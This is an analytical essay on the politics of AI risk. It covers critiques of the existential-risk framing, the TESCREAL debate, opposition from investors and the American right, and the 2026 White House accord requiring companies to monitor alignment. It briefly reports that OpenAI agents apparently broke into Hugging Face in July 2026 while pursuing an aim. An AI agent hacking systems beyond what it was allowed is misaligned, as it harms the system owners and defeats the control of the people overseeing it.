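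But the warnings of 2023 hardly relied on that part of the definition. Swoboda and colleagues find that people in the present debate mostly use "existential risk" to mean extinction, and that several prominent writers use "existential" and "catastrophic" interchangeably. They propose reserving the term mainly for extinction. That would remove the utopia from the definition, and people can fear extinction without having any hopes about space.

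### Who counts as humanity?

Feminist scholars distrust universal subjects such as "all of humanity", which can make it seem pointless to ask who in particular is at risk. Tech Policy Press takes an example from Lucy Suchman, who studies how people and machines work together. When a logician writes that a person S knows a fact p, as if it made no difference who S was, a feminist critic asks, "who is S?" Kamala Harris asked a similar question about safety in a 2023 speech in London.

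Bristow and colleagues report a blunter version, in which wealthy people worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". This is a guess about motives, but a reasonable one, because people who will never be refused a loan or a job by an algorithm have less reason to think about that problem.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro build on the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he represented all humans. They argue that AI safety does this when it classes harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to others as bias. They cite Max Tegmark's remark that once we are all extinct, other issues cease to matter, and Geoffrey Hinton's comment to Rolling Stone that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat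 to humanity than bias and discrimination.

To test this, Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent and overtook the share on ethics. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named black communities. This is partly because each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included discrimination but the definition of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial bias was very unlikely to be sorted under safety. The definitions don't fully explain why so few safety papers mention race even in passing, for instance to ask whether a safety filter treats some dialects worse than others.

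The companies' own safety frameworks are better evidence, because the companies chose what to include. Silva and Oduro find that most of them describe what a company will do if a model can help make weapons or escape control, but not what it will do if a model discriminates by race. Under Nvidia's framework, however, cases of unlawful discrimination at scale go to an ethics committee. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also covers discriminatory outcomes. Companies may deal with bias under other policies, but they seldom use those to decide whether to release a model.

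The complaint from the global South is more about who makes the rules. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), two researchers at Utrecht University, argue that what people regard as the worst case for AI depends on their culture. Someone who thinks in terms of Ubuntu, an African philosophy that locates a person's humanity in relationships with others, will understand intelligence differently from an American developer. The worst case they find more realistic than the paper-clip machine is a world in which rich countries and their companies write the rules, and everyone else must live with systems not designed for them.

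They add that such rules could cause *hermeneutical injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong people suffer when society lacks the shared concepts to make sense of their experience. If the official vocabulary of AI risk comes from a few laboratories and ministries, a community's complaint may not fit any of the categories. They propose agreeing on the main benefits and harms of AI through the United Nations. By comparison, only three African countries signed the Bletchley declaration.

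This critique is much stronger for harms short of extinction than for extinction itself, which would kill people everywhere, whatever they think intelligence is. An engineered epidemic, for example, would kill more people in places with few hospitals. Even when everyone faces the same danger, a few companies in two or three countries decide whether to take the risk, and the people who will profit least have no say in the decision.

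### One movement or several?

Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders by naming assumptions Yudkowsky and Andreessen share that a newcomer might miss. Similarly, a term such as "liberal democracy" would help a medieval peasant understand how much Republicans and Democrats agree about elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as though they held them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

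By Jaiswal's account, Gebru and Torres accept that some people working on general AI do not share these ideologies or even know how close they are to them, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race anyway. This makes the claim fairer to individuals but harder to test. If people who have never heard of Extropianism can still carry out its programme, it is not clear what evidence would count against the theory. The shared assumptions are also of very little use for predicting policy views, because they have led one man to call for air strikes on rogue data centres and another for almost no regulation.

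Another reply is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to show that software discriminates by race. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) dismisses one writer's description of AI safety as a plot by the financial elite, calling it an empty attack on character. Gebru and Torres have done far more historical work than that writer, but their history cannot show that a machine more capable than people would be easy to control.

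A claim's origins matter when people accept it on trust. A minister who trusted the names under the extinction statement would have found it useful to know that some signatories had belonged to a movement that expected superhuman machines long before there was any evidence for them.

The most important figures are the hardest for this account to explain. Hinton changed his mind about the danger only in 2023. Yoshua Bengio had known the argument for years but took it to heart only after ChatGPT. Neither came from the movements in the acronym, though they were not wholly independent of those movements, because both drew on ideas that people such as Bostrom had worked out. But neither man needed a new religion, and both had much more expertise in AI than most of the people in those movements.

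Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their historical claims. An engineer can test a bridge, or a program that reads X-rays, because she knows what it is for. Nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system meant to do any task, so they conclude that such a system is inherently unsafe and that researchers should instead build tools with defined purposes. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

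### Believers and officials

The TESCREAL account explains the early participants well. It explains why a few dozen people worked for years on a danger that hardly anyone else took seriously, and why the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI aimed at general AI when narrower products were an easier way to make money. It also explains where much of the vocabulary came from.

Ideology does much less to explain why the rise came in 2023. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and its enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. The White House considered superintelligence in 2016 and put it aside. If the ideology was already powerful then, something else must explain why governments waited seven years to act on fears about it. ChatGPT and the warnings from eminent scientists are better candidates.

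There is also no sign that the politicians had adopted the ideology. Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen did not talk about digital minds or trillions of future people, and the governments that signed the Bletchley declaration included China and Saudi Arabia, which did not share the philosophy of Oxford longtermists. Politicians and longtermists could still both use the term "AI safety", which Tech Policy Press describes as a *boundary object*, a concept that lets different groups work together because each can understand it in its own way. President Biden's executive order used "safety" for everything from civil rights to biological weapons. An official could adopt the term and consult the specialists associated with it while thinking only of hackers and epidemics.

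Governments' spending also suggests that they had not accepted the longtermist calculation, which would justify almost any expense to reduce the risk slightly. Sunak's £100 million was tiny by that standard.

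## Why did technology investors and the American right turn against the framing?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who for a while called himself a TESCREAList, wrote one of the first full attacks by an investor on the safety framing. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, he described the warnings as a moral panic, meaning a wave of fear out of proportion to its cause. He used Bruce Yandle's terms to divide those behind it into Baptists, who sincerely believed in AI risk, and bootleggers, the chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source AI. He added that anyone paid a salary or grant to spread the panic was probably a bootlegger too.

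He thought the danger was imaginary because AI is software that people write, own and control. Since it has no evolved drives, he considered it a category error to suppose that it might want to kill us. But under the argument he was answering, a machine could be dangerous if it just pursued some aim and planned well, as the OpenAI agents apparently did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

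In October 2023 Andreessen followed with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the many names for a sixty-year campaign against technology. He also argued that slowing AI would cost lives that AI could have saved, and called such deaths a form of murder. His argument depends on guesses about what AI will do, as does the longtermists' concern for the people who will never be born if we go too fast.

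Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, citing taxes and cryptocurrency rules among their reasons. That December, Andreessen told an interviewer that Biden officials had advised him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would let only a few large companies build AI and would control them closely. Nothing in Biden's executive order would have done that, but a start-up investor who heard it from officials would have had an obvious reason to change sides.

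### The technopanic argument

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who favours light regulation, had already made an academic version of this argument in a 2013 law review article on *technopanics*. He argued that people tend to imagine the worst about a new technology, and that journalists, campaigners and officials gain attention or power by exaggerating the threat. In his account, lawmakers then restrict the technology before it has hurt anyone, and nobody notices the lost benefits. Thierer thought society usually adapts, so inventors should be free to go ahead by default while governments deal with harms as they appear.

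Some panics fit this description well. In 1954 the US Senate held hearings on comic books after the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile crime. Publishers responded with a strict code of self-censorship, and a historian later found that Wertham had distorted his evidence. But a list of unfounded panics leaves out the warnings that came true. In 1974 two chemists correctly warned that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, though manufacturers called this speculation.

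Thierer's remedy also depends on correcting harms after they occur. That works for comic books, and for biased hiring software if the victims can get redress, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody to repair the damage. The remedy therefore cannot settle whether AI might cause such a disaster. And technopanics usually start with outsiders who dislike what young people are doing, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had spent his career building the technology he warned about.

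### From venture firms to the White House

Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, made the argument at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had made the same accusation from outside government in 2023.

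By then investors held several of the US government's main AI posts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, was Trump's AI and crypto czar. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser, came from Andreessen's firm. Jason Matheny had once urged effective altruists to advance their cause in the same way, by taking government jobs. When Trump launched his AI plan in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described the day as a victory lap for the "accelerationists". But the plan still called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

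In November 2025 Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires with $1 billion to spend. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, by the Fortune journalist Roytburg (2025), reports that she had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She called the result a top-down movement.

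Weiss-Blatt is right that a handful of donors pay for most of this work, and Open Philanthropy, the largest, published its grants. But the billion-dollar figure overstates the spending on publicity, because it also includes efforts to study the risk.

Sacks's further claim, that the money turned Americans against AI, is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the same polling found similar shares in Canada (40 percent) and the Netherlands (36 percent), although the donors concentrated on the United States and Britain. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about the risks of cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". The test of campaign messages that autumn supports Adelstein's view,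 since extinction came last.

### "The whole thing is a hoax"

By September 2026 the warnings were coming from people Sacks could hardly dismiss as outsiders. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei published his call for slower development, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed with Amodei. Trump replied on 14 September in a series of posts, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax like the Russia investigation, and wrote that the people spreading it were the same ones who had warned about climate change. He predicted that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's interests at heart, but gave no evidence.

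House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder reading of Trump's claim. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him telling reporters that "we've all seen this movie before" and that Trump meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years. Johnson's reading is Thierer's argument in brief, and it is also a prediction, though a much more cautious one than Trump's.

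Trump and his allies disagreed about what the executives stood to gain from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". In the same week, Vance said companies begging for regulation looked to him like a Trojan horse. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a full statement of the right's case, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to "pull the ladder up behind them" and create a duopoly under a "U.N. for AI". The same rules are unlikely both to bankrupt the leading companies and to make them a duopoly.

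Officials soon began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the term "defective altruism". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*).

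The following week, a memo on effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House, so the common description "White House memo" overstates its standing. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. A section headed "The Anthropic knot" covered Amodei's family ties, including his sister Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky. The adviser claimed that effective altruists put foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds before Americans.

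Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Dario Amodei has also denied being a member. These statements may accurately describe their own beliefs, but many of the company's early staff and funders came from the movement.

### Were the events planned?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the boldest accusation that autumn. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the July incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

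Most of its evidence is about who knows whom, and much of that is accurate. Guidelight and Encode AI helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode AI. The founders of METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated the July incident, have long histories in effective altruism. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, used to work for Moskovitz's foundation and is married to Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei.

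Other links are weak or wrong. The Review treats an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as evidence of a link, although anyone can open one. It counts Steven Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as another, although the institute exists to promote technological progress. It also names Tallinn as leader of the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Max Tegmark.

Even accurate links prove little when the search for them is this broad. If, hypothetically, 90 percent of experienced people in AI safety had some tie to the movement through a grant, a job, a friendship or a forum account, six people picked at random from that group would all have such a tie 53 percent of the time, even if nobody had planned it. The same method could connect the Review to Sacks, who once edited it, and to his old PayPal colleague Peter Thiel, who co-founded it, but those links would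 not show that Sacks commissioned the article.

The ties raise a real question about independence. Amodei wants outside evaluators working in every frontier company, and the best-qualified evaluators share donors, friends and former employers with people at Anthropic. Auditors with these ties can still be honest, but Congress would be right to want some without them.

The evidence of planning is mostly about timing. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but within 15 minutes of his post three accounts had shared the thread, including those of Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Over the next two days Coxon appeared in five major news outlets.

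So Coxon planned his announcement with at least one newspaper, and he probably had help. People who leave a company to make accusations often contact a newspaper beforehand, partly because it needs time to check what they say. Calvin and Kokotajlo may have known in advance, but they could also have found out from the interview, which had already been public for 18 minutes.

None of this connects Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay, except that the essay came out three days later. Coxon had attacked Amodei's company, Anthropic, two months before it sold shares to the public, and a network managing events on Anthropic's behalf would have been very unlikely to start with such an attack.

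The Review also casts suspicion on Congress. Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another bill the same day. By the Review's count, Anthropic is Obernolte's top campaign contributor and Lieu's second. Those contributions are a good reason to read their bills closely. But prominent safety groups had rejected a draft bill that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, so he was evidently not following those groups' instructions.

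Politico's evidence in 2023 included a private email about the licensing plan at RAND. The Review has nothing similar, so the case for a premeditated campaign shows only that people who had expected such an incident for years were ready when it happened. John Kingdon would have predicted the same readiness from any well-organised interest group.

### The movement's replies

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine relief inspired the founders of effective altruism, at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he writes that the memo exaggerated his importance and dug up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 percent would spend the movement's resources on present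 human and animal suffering and 35 percent on long-term causes, which then included AI.

Singer says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised the attention that some effective altruists give to extinction. He now thinks controlling AI is no longer a long-term question. He also points to an Ipsos poll published in March 2026 in which 66 percent of American adults agreed that AI needs to be slowed down, which makes it hard to present the idea as the belief of a small group.

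Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, admitted that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, he said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development have received much more money for years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of the donation platform Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold.

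These replies answer the claim that effective altruism is a front for AI doom. They are weaker against the narrower claim that effective altruists have great influence over AI safety, which Robinson did not deny. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* criticizes the movement's breadth, arguing that it used global poverty to attract recruits and then led them to AI.

The memo also touched on a sincere disagreement about values. Effective altruists think a stranger's life abroad matters as much as a neighbour's, while an essay in Compact on "misanthropic altruism" argues that our obligations should begin with the people closest to us. Many readers will agree with Compact, but people who put family first have at least as much reason as effective altruists to ask whether AI could kill their families.

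*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by Hindustan Times, made a similar complaint about the administration's attacks. It said the movement's critics preferred "to play the nerd than the ball", attacking the people rather than their ideas. The editorial called the movement's moral calculations dangerous in places and said effective altruists had probably sped up AI by helping to start rival laboratories, but it credited them with predicting AI's rapid progress.

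### Trump's divided advisers

Trump's staff were less sure than he was that the danger was a hoax. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, reports that senior officials described Anthropic's Mythos model as a "red flashing light" because it could be used for cyberattacks. Officials spent months on an executive order that would have put new models through an extended government review. In May 2026, Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March to join an advisory council, called Trump at the last minute and persuaded him to scrap the order.

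Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were surprised. Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banks. Trump later signed a slimmed-down order at their urging, and they kept meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia pressed Trump to keep rules light.

That summer Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk told Trump that the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump did not set it up. Musk publicly endorsed slower AI development but helped to stall one means of supervising it.

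On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. Amodei, Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg signed, with Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
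- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

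Sacks's side won on enforcement but made concessions on the nature of the problem. The companies agreed to monitor alignment and to prevent their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Trump put his name to a text about preventing the loss of control two weeks after calling it a hoax.

### Two attacks on the same donors

The AI ethics community had criticised the same billionaires, and the companies' motives, for years. When Trump's officials took up the subject, left-wing writers ended up sharing an opponent with him. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that effective altruism appeals to the very rich because it makes pursuing wealth look noble. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks the philosophy's excesses are far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complains about.

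The two groups want opposite policies. Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker argue that fear of future machines protects companies from rules about what their products do now, so they want stronger rules. Andreessen and Sacks believe the fear will produce rules that stifle start-ups and help China, so they want fewer. That September, Sacks said existing law on product liability and fraud was largely sufficient. Andreessen's manifesto rejects both the ethicists' work and the work on existential risk.

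They also disagree about the technology. Many in the AI ethics community think companies exaggerate both the good and the harm AI can do. Trump expects it to drive more growth than oil or the internet did, and has written that whoever wins AI wins. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) likens AI, as he sees it, to a dangerous dog that only a strong owner can control. Someone can believe both that AI will decide which country leads the world and that it will never escape its owners, but they need to explain why the owners would keep control, and calling the risk a "hoax" doesn't do that.

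Some critics of the companies now combine parts of both positions. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said that people can't trust what "self-interested billionaires" say but should take seriously their warning that the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict rules covering both existing and future harm.

The right was not united either. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Their request resembles the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. Humans First, the group behind the letter, has roots among effective altruists, so opponents called it a fake grassroots campaign. Bannon does not appear to be acting as a front for anyone, since he had already signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

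Some of those who accuse others of self-interest also have a financial interest in AI. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Sacks's firm has stakes in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and in many AI start-ups. Ethics rules required it to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings, and some of his colleagues privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Nvidia sells AI chips and has blamed "AI doomers" for Republican proposals to limit chip exports to China. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic doesn't make his wrong.

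### What money cannot explain

The election of a president who owed nothing to donors aligned with effective altruism explains the panic's decline better than donor spending does. If those donors had created the panic, it should have risen and fallen with their spending, but it declined while the movement still had ample funds. Compact counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism in 2025, though much of that went to causes other than AI. That same year, Vance mocked safety in Paris and both safety institutes changed their names.

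The industry's political fund, Leading the Future, had $100 million, and Brockman and his wife gave Trump's political organisations $25 million. But if the industry had prevailed only because it had more money, the framing's return in 2026 would be harder to explain, since the industry still had that money and executives could ring the president. Even in 2025 the fund's results were mixed. Its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state AI safety bill, was not a frontrunner for Congress, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

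The change inside the administration followed advances in the technology. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and attributed this to a new class of models that could find security flaws extraordinarily fast. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. Bessent and Wiles, who had no known ties to effective altruism and worked for a president who despised it, had grown worried about what AI could do to banks and power utilities.

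Grants still mattered, because they had funded METR and Redwood Research, which both had investigators ready when people wanted to know what the agents had done. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Two months earlier, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, had traced the push for AI safety to a dystopian ideology.
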